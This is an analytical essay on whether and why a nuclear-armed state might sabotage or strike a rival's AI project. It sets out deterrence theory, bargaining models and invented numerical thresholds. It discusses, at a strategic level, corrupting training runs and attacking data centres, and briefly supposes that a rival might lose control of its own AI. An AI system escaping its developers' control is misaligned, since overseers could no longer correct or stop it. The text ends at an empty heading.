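# Why a state might attack a rival's AI project: fear of losing its nuclear deterrent or fear of wider dominance

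## What fears could lead a state to attack a rival's AI project?

Several American companies say they want to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at most or all mental work, and some developers in other countries want the same. Scholars of international relations have begun to ask whether a nuclear-armed state would use sabotage or force to stop a rival from building such AI first, and why.

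TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes a situation in which China pulls ahead of the United States and American intelligence reports that the best Chinese system is about to take over the work of improving itself. Washington could try to catch up, bargain, or wreck the project by hacking the data centre or hitting it with a missile. The article suggests that Washington might threaten cyberattacks. It also describes the reverse case, in which Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin watches an American laboratory reach the same point. People now discuss military strikes in public too. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("mad proposal", 2026), a German news report, attributes to an American expert the idea of targeted strikes on Chinese data centres.

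A state that attacks a nuclear-armed rival's AI project risks nuclear war over a data center that has killed nobody. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either power going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a lead it could not counter. The attacker would have to fear something about as much as a nuclear exchange. It might fear losing its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, or being dominated by other means even with its nuclear arsenal intact.

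### What the rival might build

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. Definitions of AGI vary, and the differences affect how much there is to fear. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines it as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Karl Mueller, who studies deterrence at the RAND Corporation, also requires that AGI be able to improve itself and create new applications without human help, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Software that does the work of a competent employee is a large economic asset, but a state whose software can improve itself might leave everyone else behind.

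In an intelligence explosion, rapid progress feeds on itself because AI does the work of improving AI. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps growing and nobody agrees to slow down. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. For a lagging state, the dispute is about how much time it has to respond. It would have time for countermeasures if a rival needed twenty years to turn clever software into weapons, but might not if the rival needed only two.

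The most extreme form of dominance is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that no rival could stop its holder from getting its way. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use a strict version, in which the holder gets its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and can keep doing so indefinitely. They doubt that anyone can reach it, because the holder would first have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it finds acceptable. This would be very hard against a nuclear-armed rival. Complete dominance over such a rival therefore requires overcoming its nuclear deterrent, though lesser kinds of dominance may not.

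### What counts as an attack

A *preventive attack* uses force or sabotage to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. Bombing a data centre while a model is still in training is preventive, because the model is not yet a threat. A *preemptive attack* responds to an attack that the state believes is imminent, for example by hitting missiles whose crews are preparing to fire them. Mueller notes that preemptive war may be lawful, while preventive war usually is not.

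His idea of a preventive attack is broad. The target could be a laboratory, a chip foundry, a data centre, the power supply, the model itself, or people, from researchers to investors. The means include long-range missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination, threats and psychological warfare. Ordinary peaceful competition, such as hiring away a rival's engineers, does not count. The breadth matters because secretly corrupting training data and launching a missile strike carry very different risks of war, and a fear too weak to justify the strike might still justify corrupting the data.

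*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of attacks on AI projects already restrains the leading powers, a deterrence regime it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

### How a state could lose its deterrent

Nuclear deterrence rests on *second-strike capability*, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. This depends more on how many warheads would survive than on how many a state owns. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained how states arrange for enough to survive. The United States keeps missiles in silos and on submarines, and also has bombers.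 Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks.

A *disarming strike* destroys or disables so much of a state's nuclear force that the state cannot retaliate effectively. *Disarmament fear* is the fear that a rival's AI will take away a state's second-strike capability, either by making such a strike possible or by making retaliation futile. Disarmament here means losing the deterrent involuntarily, not giving up weapons by treaty.

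Lalwani names three ways to remove a rival's ability to strike back: destroy the whole arsenal, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences so good that retaliation is no longer a credible threat. An attacker would probably need some of each, almost simultaneously. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists what the attacker must do. Many nuclear states plan to launch as soon as their sensors report incoming missiles, so the attacker has to confuse that warning system or outrun it, for instance with submarine-launched missiles on low trajectories that cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. It also has to hit the silos, whose positions are known but which survive almost anything short of a direct hit, and find the mobile launchers and track them long enough to strike. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that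 the attacker must destroy the bombers at the same moment.

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to destroy. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so if even one survived, the attacker probably couldn't achieve anything it could call victory. Missile defence would have to stop any missiles that survived the attack. Pimpale also identifies a political obstacle, the taboo on using nuclear weapons. He thinks very accurate, low-yield warheads could weaken this taboo by reducing expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands.

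AI might first help a state find its rival's nuclear forces. In the scenario Winter-Levy finds most plausible, machine learning locates submarines by combining sonar readings, the magnetic disturbance from their steel hulls and satellite radar images of their faint wakes, while underwater drones patrol and report what they detect. The same systems might pick out mobile launchers on land. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that autonomous weapons could knock out command posts and nuclear weapons especially quickly.

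Pimpale puts more weight on cost. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender loses any spending race. If AI does most of the design and engineering and the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, the defender gains the advantage, and a state with a large AI lead could afford to surround itself with interceptors. That example assumes a hundredfold cut, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would lower the interceptor's price only to that of the missile.

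There are also physical reasons to doubt that a disarming strike would work. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, decoys can imitate a submarine's sound, and the attacker has to find every submarine at the same time. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that AGI will not make a reliable disarming strike possible. But a government acts on what it believes, and in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the editors observe that fear of such a strike could set off a preventive attack even if the strike were technically infeasible.

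### Sorting the motives

In a footnote to his chapter, Mueller lists four capabilities that advocates of AGI say it could give a state. He presents them as hypotheses.

- Offensive military and cyber power that other states cannot defend against.
- Strategic defences that make the state invulnerable, particularly to a large nuclear strike.
- Economic growth so explosive that it changes the distribution of power in the world.
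- Tools for controlling information that can manipulate a rival's political system from outside.

The fear that a rival's AI project will produce invulnerable defences is part of the fear of losing the nuclear deterrent. A perfect missile shield would take away a state's second strike without destroying any of its warheads, so its missiles would no longer deter the rival.

Fears of explosive growth and information control are mainly *dominance fears*, meaning fears that a rival will overpower the state through economic, conventional military, cyber or political means. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr writes that either great power may fear economic, technological and military subjugation. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* describes a slower form, in which militaries adopt AGI at scale and the balance between them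 shifts without any single wonder weapon.

A rival's offensive AI can raise either fear, depending on what it can attack. An AI that can locate submarines or cut the link between a president and the missile crews raises the fear of losing the nuclear deterrent, while one that can shut down the power grid or win a conventional war over Taiwan raises the fear of wider dominance. RAND calls a sudden, overwhelming attack through an enemy's cyber defences a "splendid first cyber strike", after the strategists' term for a disarming nuclear attack, the "splendid first strike". The two are only partly alike, because a country can lose its banks and electricity in an afternoon and still have submarines at sea.

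One way to separate the motives is to ask whether the worried government would still attack the rival's data centres if it knew for certain that its submarines would stay hidden, its orders would get through and its missiles would reach their targets. If it would not, it was driven by fear of losing its nuclear deterrent, and if it would, it was afraid of something else.

Governments will rarely have only one of these fears, because the capabilities behind them overlap. Economic growth pays for interceptors and satellites, so an economic lead today could become a nuclear threat in ten years. Pimpale's whole argument depends on that link. Information control can also undermine the deterrent. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers an attacker that leaves the arsenal intact but stops it from deterring anything, either by persuading its owner not to fire or by taking away the owner's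 power in steps too small to be worth a nuclear war.

"Dominance" also covers losses of very different sizes. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which examines whether China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, counts it as near-total disempowerment if the Chinese Communist Party loses power entirely or if China stops being a great power. A working nuclear deterrent offers some protection against an outside attempt to remove the Party from power. Winter-Levy gives the example of Russia, whose economy is about a fifteenth the size of America's but which Washington still cannot push very far on matters Moscow considers vital. It is much harder to see how a deterrent would protect a country from slowly losing its great-power status. Much of the disagreement over motives is about whether leaders would see that loss as something they could live with or as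 close to the end of the state.

### Motives outside the two fears

A government might also attack because it thinks the rival is about to lose control of its own AI. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as a separate reason for sabotage, and Rendall and colleagues call it the new danger in an AI race, alongside the familiar dangers of falling behind and war. This fear differs from the fear of being disarmed or dominated by the rival, because the rival state would not end up in charge. Neither the rival's good intentions nor a promise never to use its AI against anyone would ease it. In principle, a reckless ally could cause the same fear.

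Mueller notes that a state which already had AGI might also launch a preventive attack on others to keep its lead. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states would go to war to secure the advantages of AGI as well as to deny them to rivals. Data centres could also be attacked in a war that began over something else, such as Taiwan.

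Each motive implies a different attack. A state that fears for its deterrent would watch for signs that the rival can track submarines or is putting interceptors into orbit, and it might prefer to attack those systems rather than the data centres. It could wait for such signs only if it trusted itself to act in time; Pimpale warns that sabotage of the AI works only before the rival has trained systems that are good enough. A state that fears economic or political domination would treat the AI lead itself as the warning sign, so it would have reason to move sooner, against chips, power supplies, researchers or the training run. A state that fears an uncontrolled AI would have reason to target whichever project looks most careless, even if that project is not the most advanced.

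An attack is more likely if the prospect of economic or political subordination is enough for leaders to risk nuclear war, because a rival could create that prospect without building any new weapons. If they would take that risk only to keep their nuclear deterrent, an attack becomes likely only once they believe the rival's AI could eliminate it, which many specialists think is close to impossible.

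## When does fear of a future loss make it rational to attack now?

A government that fears a rival's AI project could bargain instead of attacking it. It is still strong enough to make threats and to offer something in return for restraint, and the rival presumably wants to keep its data centres. A war would destroy things the two could have shared, so some deal should leave both better off than fighting. Political scientists have long asked why governments sometimes fight even when they understand this, and one of the standard answers fits AI well.

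### Why a deal should beat a war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, uses a $100 example to show why war is puzzling. Two players can agree on how to split the money, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The more destructive a war would be, the more deals both sides prefer to it, so nuclear powers should have many such deals available.

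The argument assumes that leaders do not like gambling with their country's survival, and that they can divide whatever is in dispute or compensate each other for it. Fearon thinks both assumptions are usually true. In his view, saying that a state expected to gain from a war, or that its rival was growing stronger, therefore explains little unless one also explains what stopped the two from reaching a deal.

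Secrecy can stop governments from reaching a deal that would avoid war. Each knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has reasons to bluff. AI could make this worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead. But Fearon's other explanation for war applies even when governments know everything about each other.

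### How a coming shift in power spoils the deal

A *commitment problem* arises when a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future power, so a deal made today may not hold. Suppose a lagging state agrees to leave its rival's data centres alone, and the rival promises to share the gains from AI and make no threats. Once the rival has the AI, nobody can hold it to the promise. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, an article on the academic blog Political Violence at a Glance, notes that both sides would like a guarantee but know it would be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

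In Fearon's model, state A is rising and state B is declining. In each round A demands a share of whatever they dispute, and B either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war gets the whole of what they dispute from then on. A's chance of winning starts at p₁, rises to p₂ in the second round, and stays there. A benefit one round away is worth a fraction δ of the same benefit today, and war reduces B's payoff by k.

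From the second round on, A will demand so much that B is only just willing to accept it. B can see this coming. The most A can do to prevent an attack is to let B have everything in the first round, and B will attack anyway if

δp₂ − p₁ > k(1 − δ)²

In words, B attacks if the coming fall in its military power is too large compared with what war would cost it.

In an invented example, A's chance of winning rises from 30% to 70%, δ is 0.9, k is 2, and the whole stake is worth 1 per round, or 10 over all rounds. If B fights at once, it has a 70% chance of winning the full 10, minus the cost of 2, which comes to 5. If it keeps the peace, it gets 1 in the first round and a tenth of each later round's stake, worth only 1.9 in total, so it attacks. If A's chance were going to rise only to 35%, peace would be worth 5.05 and B would hold off.

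In Fearon's phrase, B "fears the peace it will have to accept". It doesn't expect A to attack it later, and neither state is mistaken or especially greedy. The same is true of both fears about AI. A state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may worry less about incoming missiles than about demands it can no longer refuse. A state that expects its rival's economy to dwarf its own is also worried about future demands, but the two states would differ in how much they had to give up.

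Fearon notes that B also has a commitment problem. If B could commit to fighting later rather than giving in, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no reason to attack now. Nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike make such a threat somewhat credible, though a rival may still doubt that anyone would carry it out over a trade dispute.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, measures the cost of war differently, as the fraction d of the stake that fighting destroys. If both states are patient, B attacks when

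Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning from one round to the next. A war that destroys a fifth of everything is rational for B only if Δ is more than 25 percentage points. If the war destroys half of everything, Δ would have to be more than 100 points, which is impossible. No rise in a rival's power, however fast, could justify starting a war that was certain to be that destructive. A preventive attack on a nuclear power can make sense in this model only if it will probably not end in nuclear war.

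The condition also depends on how suddenly power shifts. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's in which states bargain over things that are themselves sources of power, such as territory. As long as each small concession makes the rising state only slightly stronger, the two never fight, because the rising state keeps its demands just within what the other will tolerate. War breaks out only if a concession causes a jump in power, as handing over a mountain pass might. If d is Powell's measure of the losses from fighting, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d).

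An AI that suddenly makes submarines detectable would be a jump of this kind. An economic lead that widens every year looks more like a series of small concessions, which is a theoretical reason to think that fear for the deterrent is the more dangerous of the two. But an intelligence explosion could turn the economic shift into a jump as well. Even gradual change could lead to an attack, because nobody may be able to control the pace of an AI boom the way a conqueror can pace its demands, and a patient government could add up the small losses it expects and attack over the total.

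Powell also describes a motive for war that requires no shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely, but at such expense that fighting looks cheaper, a possibility Eisenhower raised about the Soviet Union in 1953. Keeping submarines hidden from AI trackers that improve every year could become that expensive. Against a nuclear rival, though, deterrence would have to be very expensive before war looked cheaper.

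### A simple rule for the decision

In these models war is all or nothing, and the winner keeps everything. Sabotaging a data centre is a smaller and messier act. It may fail, and the response could be anything from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear exchange. The following rule is only an illustration, with invented numbers, but it separates the judgements that a government would have to make. Attack if

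s·q·L > r·N + c

- q is the chance that the feared capability arrives if nobody interferes.
- L is the loss if it does.
- s is the chance that the attack prevents it.
- r is the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war.
- N is the loss from that war.
- c is everything else the attack costs, such as sanctions or conventional retaliation.

If the government does nothing, its expected loss is qL. If it attacks, it still faces (1 − s)qL, because the attack may not work, and it takes on rN + c as well. Attacking is better when the expected loss it removes, sqL, is larger than the expected loss it adds. The attack becomes worthwhile once q is above the threshold

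q* = (rN + c)/(sL)

The risk r is the *extra* risk of nuclear war that an attack would add, so a government that believes war is coming anyway would put r lower. L should include only losses that the rival could not credibly promise to spare the government, which is how the commitment problem enters the rule. If promises were fully reliable, L would be small however powerful the rival became. Patell and Guest think the United States would struggle to make such promises credible to adversaries who are sure that the US will gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it against them. They are more hopeful about adversaries who are unsure, and consider this the more realistic case.

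Suppose that nuclear war counts as a loss of 100, and that an attack has a 5% chance of causing one, brings other losses of 2, and has a 50% chance of working. The expected loss from attacking is then 5 + 2 = 7. If losing the nuclear deterrent counts as a loss of 80, the threshold is 7 / (0.5 × 80), or 17.5%. If economic eclipse counts as a loss of 20, the threshold is 7 / (0.5 × 20), or 70%. Doubling the risk of nuclear war raises the expected loss from attacking to 12.

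| Feared outcome | Loss (L) | Threshold if r = 5% | Threshold if r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the nuclear deterrent | 80 | 17.5% | 30% |
| Economic eclipse | 20 | 70% | 120%, so never worthwhile |

At the higher risk, a government would not attack to prevent its economic eclipse even if that were certain, but it would attack to save its deterrent if it thought the chance of losing it was about one in three. The ratio between the two thresholds depends only on the size of the losses. If one outcome is four times as bad as the other, it justifies the same attack at a quarter of the probability.

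The same AI project could threaten both losses, and one attack might prevent both. Suppose leaders see a 10% chance of losing the deterrent and a 50% chance of economic eclipse. With r at 5%, neither fear alone justifies an attack, because the attack would prevent expected losses of 4 and 5 respectively, while attacking would itself bring a loss of 7. Together the prevented losses come to 9, which is enough to justify the attack. Adding them overstates the case if losing the deterrent would also bring economic subordination. Still, a government might attack because of both fears when neither would have been enough alone, and then it makes little sense to ask which one was the real motive.

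### What could reverse the ranking

The ranking depends heavily on the guess that economic eclipse is only a quarter as bad as losing the deterrent. If leaders thought the two equally bad, the thresholds would be the same, and the more likely outcome would be the stronger reason to attack. Even a modest increase in L for eclipse, from 20 to 28, makes an attack worthwhile when the chance of eclipse is 50% and the risk of nuclear war is 5%.

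Leaders may also judge a loss differently from their citizens. Powell models a state with two factions and shows that the ruling faction may choose a war that makes the country as a whole worse off, if fighting and winning improves that faction's chances of staying in power. A ruling party that expected a rival's AI to end its rule might put L near 80 even if most of its citizens would put it near zero.

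A large difference in probability could also outweigh the difference in loss. If leaders see a 15% chance of losing the deterrent and a 75% chance of economic eclipse, with r at 5%, only the economic fear is above its threshold. These probabilities are the leaders' own estimates. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while there is no concrete evidence of it, which would keep q low for both fears. Visible economic effects might then convince a government of the economic threat long before anyone demonstrated a way to find submarines.

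A covert attack lowers the threshold for both fears. If quietly corrupting a training run has only a 20% chance of working, but also only a 0.5% chance of causing nuclear war and other costs of 0.5, the expected cost of attacking falls to 1. The thresholds are then about 6% for loss of the deterrent and 25% for economic eclipse. Fear of losing the deterrent still justifies an attack at a lower probability, but fear of economic eclipse may now be enough on its own. However, Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme.

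The rule so far also assumes that a successful attack prevents the loss for good. *Against racing to AGI* argues that threats of sabotage would probably slow AI down rather than stop it permanently, and the same is probably true of sabotage itself. A rival that loses a data centre still has its researchers and what they have learned. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) raises a related objection, that the theory of preventive war does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem that caused the war. In Fearon's model the problem disappears because the winner keeps everything, but after an air strike on a data centre the problem would return, probably with a more hostile rival.

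If leaders discount future losses by 5% a year, postponing a permanent loss of 80 by one year reduces it by only about 4. With a 50% chance of success, the attack has an expected benefit of about 2, less than the 7 the attacker would lose by attacking, so it is a bad idea even if the future loss is certain. But a year might be enough for the attacker to catch up in AI and keep its economic position for good. The attack could then prevent the entire economic loss of 20 while only postponing the loss of the deterrent, which would make the economic fear the better reason to attack. If the attacker could instead use the year to make its missiles and submarines much harder to find, the delay would be worth far more to a state that feared for its deterrent.

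### Attacking now or waiting

The threshold comes from comparing attacking now with never attacking, but a government can also wait and decide later. Suppose leaders put the chance of losing their deterrent at 30%, well above the threshold of 17.5%, and know that in a year they will find out for certain whether the capability is coming. Attacking now has an expected net gain of 5. Waiting, and attacking only if the capability is coming, has an expected net gain of 9.9, because there is a 70% chance that they will never have to run the risk of attacking.

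That is a strong argument for patience, but only if the attack will still work next year. If its chance of success will fall from 50% to below about 30%, attacking now is better. Strategists call this a closing window. It could close if the rival disperses its computers, copies the trained model to other sites or improves its cyber defences. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better monitoring and security could make covert sabotage harder and harder, until a state that wanted to stop a project could threaten it only with missiles. Waiting would then both lower s and raise r.

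Delaying an attack is riskiest for a state that fears losing its nuclear deterrent. Once the rival can carry out a disarming strike, it has much less reason to fear retaliation for anything it does, including how it responds to sabotage. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that if a technology would give its owner a clear incentive to start a war, others may have an incentive to start one before it comes online. Powell's analysis helps explain this incentive, since a state that passes up the advantage of striking first in effect hands some power to its rival.

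If a government knew exactly when it would lose the chance to attack effectively, it could wait until just before then and learn as much as possible in the meantime. Without that knowledge, it has to attack earlier or accept that it may be too late. An intelligence explosion would make the date especially hard to judge.

Discounting, by contrast, weakens the case for attacking now, because the risk of nuclear war comes at once and the loss the attack is meant to prevent comes later. At 5% a year, a loss ten years away counts for about 60% of its full value. The threshold probability for an attack to save the deterrent rises from 17.5% to 29%. For an attack to prevent economic eclipse, it rises from 70% to 117%, so the attack is no longer worthwhile at any probability. If the loss is only five years away, the thresholds are 23% and 90%.

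Caring about the future usually makes cooperation easier, but in Fearon's condition it makes war more likely. In the earlier example, B attacked when δ was 0.9, but if δ were 0.4, it would keep the peace and take its one good round. Leaders who think only about the next few years have little reason to fight a preventive war over a distant loss. Fast AI progress would remove some of this restraint by bringing the loss within those few years. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's leading systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

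### Racing to launch and striking first

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) applies similar arithmetic to the decision to launch AGI. The paper uses "preemption" to mean deploying AGI before a rival does, and its model includes no attacks. Two states decide when to launch. V is the value of AGI, I is the investment it requires, and π is the chance that the system does what its makers intend. If it does not, a global catastrophe follows and each state loses D.

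In the simplest version the state that launches first takes the whole prize and the other gets nothing, but a catastrophe hits both equally. D therefore drops out of the comparison between leading and following, and a state will race to launch once V is above

I/π

Launching is worthwhile in itself only if V is above

(I + (1 − π)D)/π

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where states race to launch even though they expect to lose by doing so. If I is 2, π is 50% and D is 100, states start racing when V reaches 4, but launching has a positive expected value only when V is above 104.

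Tan compares this with a nuclear first strike. Now π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the cost of retaliation, and a state that waits simply survives. The threshold for striking is

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

In the nuclear case, D still affects the decision, because a state can avoid the catastrophe by waiting. Deterrence therefore works there, but it fails in the race to launch, where waiting does not avoid the catastrophe.

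This threshold has the same form as the rule for attacking an AI project, with the costs and risks divided by the chance of success, but it is much higher. With the numbers above, a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only for a prize of more than 104, which exceeds the loss from nuclear war. An attack on an AI project with the same 50% chance of success is worthwhile once the expected loss, qL, exceeds 14. The thresholds differ because every failed first strike in Tan's model leads to nuclear retaliation, whereas the attack on the AI project carries a 5% risk of nuclear war. If that risk, r, were 50%, the two thresholds would be identical. The case for a preventive attack therefore depends largely on the belief that a nuclear-armed rival would tolerate it.

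Tan's results for the race assume that AGI lets its owner dominate the other state in every domain, leaving that state with no credible second strike. But it is disputed whether a nuclear deterrent would survive. If the state that comes second keeps a share S of the value V, states start racing only when V reaches I/((1 − 2S)π). If it keeps a quarter, this threshold is twice as high as if it kept nothing, and if it keeps half, there is no reason to race. A working deterrent might secure such a share by limiting what the leader could take.

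Tan also raises the possibility that a lagging state, on learning that its rival is close, will rush out an unsafe system of its own in self-defence. The simple rule leaves out this alternative to attacking. D cancels out of a decision to race but would not cancel out of a decision to attack, because launching its own AI first leaves the danger of a catastrophe in place, while wrecking the rival's project could remove or at least postpone it. A government that feared an uncontrolled AI would have to add that danger to the losses that an attack might prevent, which would lower its threshold for attacking.

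## Why might losing nuclear retaliation be the only fear that justifies an attack?

Fearon, who built the bargaining model, also gives reasons to think that being overtaken economically is far less dangerous than losing the nuclear deterrent. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his 2025 chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons has no good reason to panic over a rival's lead in AI, and that AI is unlikely to take that ability away.

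### What nuclear weapons changed

Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, thinks this mattered more to the nuclear revolution than the size of the explosions. Before 1945, a country's safety from invasion depended on how many soldiers, tanks and aircraft it had compared with its enemies, which in turn depended on its population, economy and allies. A country whose nuclear weapons would survive an attack can still destroy the winner's cities even if it loses every battle.

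Winter-Levy's example is North Korea. By his figures, it has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Such a country would once have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today nobody can safely invade it because it has nuclear weapons. The United States has thousands more warheads, but this has not helped it make Kim Jong Un stop building his own. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy says that the American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Even if AI made them ten thousand times the size, invading North Korea would be no safer.

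North Korea's nuclear weapons are only part of what keeps the country safe. Fearon mentions in a footnote that Seoul lies within range of a devastating conventional bombardment, and the Kim family held power for decades before North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. But the example still shows that an enormous economic lead need not give a state the power to overthrow a hostile government.

Fearon compares a conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side tends to win and can win even if its opponent cares more about the result. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few nuclear weapons. The side that cares more may bid higher even after its army has lost. Kim, North Korea's leader, probably cares more about staying in power than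 any foreign government cares about removing him, and everyone knows it.

An AI lead would help a state win contests decided by strength. It would help much less in a dispute over its rival's survival that depends on how much risk of nuclear war each side will accept, because the rival could always raise that risk. Nuclear war remains possible, and Fearon thinks it becomes more likely the more both sides care about what they are disputing, as they did over Berlin and Cuba.

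A state that bombed a rival's data centre would risk nuclear war, because the rival also has nuclear weapons and might care a great deal about its AI project. A lagging state with a working deterrent would be taking that risk to avoid a kind of domination that its deterrent already limits.

### Two claims in one argument

Fearon sees only two ways in which AI could bring back the military competition that existed before nuclear deterrence, through a disarming strike or through a perfect or nearly perfect defence against nuclear attack. He makes an exception for AI that can control people's minds, since a rival that controlled a state's leaders would be a greater threat than one that could destroy or block its missiles.

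This argument contains two claims, and a reader could accept one without the other. The first is that as long as a state can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, a rival's dominance in other respects does not justify an attack. The second is that states will keep that ability. If both claims are true, neither fear justifies attacking an AI project. If only the first is true, losing the ability to retaliate is the one fear that could. Fearon accepts both claims and concludes that neither AI "wonder weapons" nor an AI-driven shift in the balance of power is likely enough to warrant attacking first.

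Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that as long as nuclear deterrence holds, AI may give a great power very large economic and military advantages without letting it dominate another completely. If deterrence fails, the leading state might face no effective check. Winter-Levy adds that governments know what nuclear war looks like, whereas life after a rival wins the AI race is very hard to picture and might not be so bad. He is discussing a state tempted to launch a disarming strike, but a state tempted to bomb a data centre would similarly have to weigh the risk of nuclear war against the less certain harm of a rival winning the AI race.

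In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that if AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not "rule the world". If America lost the race, it could no longer police the globe, but it could still defend its own territory. If AGI breaks deterrence, they expect grave danger whoever wins. A country that became the only working nuclear power could demand tribute from the others or annex large parts of the world.

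*AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reaches a similar position starting from the case for a restrained American foreign policy. On this view, a rival's lead in AI matters only if it is big enough to threaten the American homeland, which nuclear deterrence helps protect.

Apart from Fearon, these writers mostly describe what the leading state could do with its AI, not whether the lagging state should attack. That depends on how bad domination would be if nuclear weapons still limited it. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize territory of marginal importance to a nuclear rival, and Goldstein and Salib expect the leading state to win proxy wars. The conditional claim is therefore strongest for invasion and the overthrow of a government, and weaker for losses that nuclear threats cannot deter.

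### Why retaliation would probably survive

Fearon's main reason for the factual claim is that a disarming strike has too many parts that all have to work. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, it has about a 90% chance of destroying all the submarines, but only about a 33% chance of destroying all 110 targets. To have a 90% chance of destroying everything, it would need a success rate of about 99.9% against each target. These figures are invented, and real failures would come in clusters, because one software flaw could spoil the whole attack.

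The attacker also cannot find out whether its success rate is 99.9% or 80%, because it cannot rehearse a disarming strike against the real target the way engineers can test an air traffic system by running it every day. A simulation is only as good as its assumptions. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. She doubts that he would simply believe it, let alone launch hundreds of warheads because of it.

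The defender can make the attacker's problem harder, often cheaply.

- **Decoys and concealment.** Netting over roads and dummy launchers give the attacker more objects to watch and less confidence in each sighting.
- **Randomisation.** If a commander chooses between routes by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the choice before the order goes out.
- **Air gaps.** Keeping computers physically separate from outside networks makes them much harder to hack. Where radio links are unavoidable, Fearon suggests combining encryption with printed tables of random codes.
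- **Other means of delivery.** A missile shield does not stop a bomb that arrives by another route. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon asks why smugglers who bring in tonnes of drugs could not bring in a small nuclear device.

Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that if missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, America, Russia and China could keep theirs in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

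Cutting the link between leaders and their weapons would not be enough by itself. Lalwani says the American command system consists of more than 150 systems, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister for the commander to open after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead. Fearon adds that the damage from a cyberattack would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

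Missile defence looks even less promising. Winter-Levy cites an estimated cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably shoot down a single North Korean missile soon after launch. It would need so many because the interceptors orbit the planet, and only a few would be close enough to the launch site at any moment.

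Fearon also objects more generally to predictions that AI will overcome these obstacles. If AI could do anything that the laws of physics allow, he writes, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing for such powers would make no sense, because people couldn't trust even their own government with them. A state that justifies attacking a rival's project by assuming an all-powerful AI should therefore, by the same reasoning, shut down its own project too.

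### Can AI make sense of the data?

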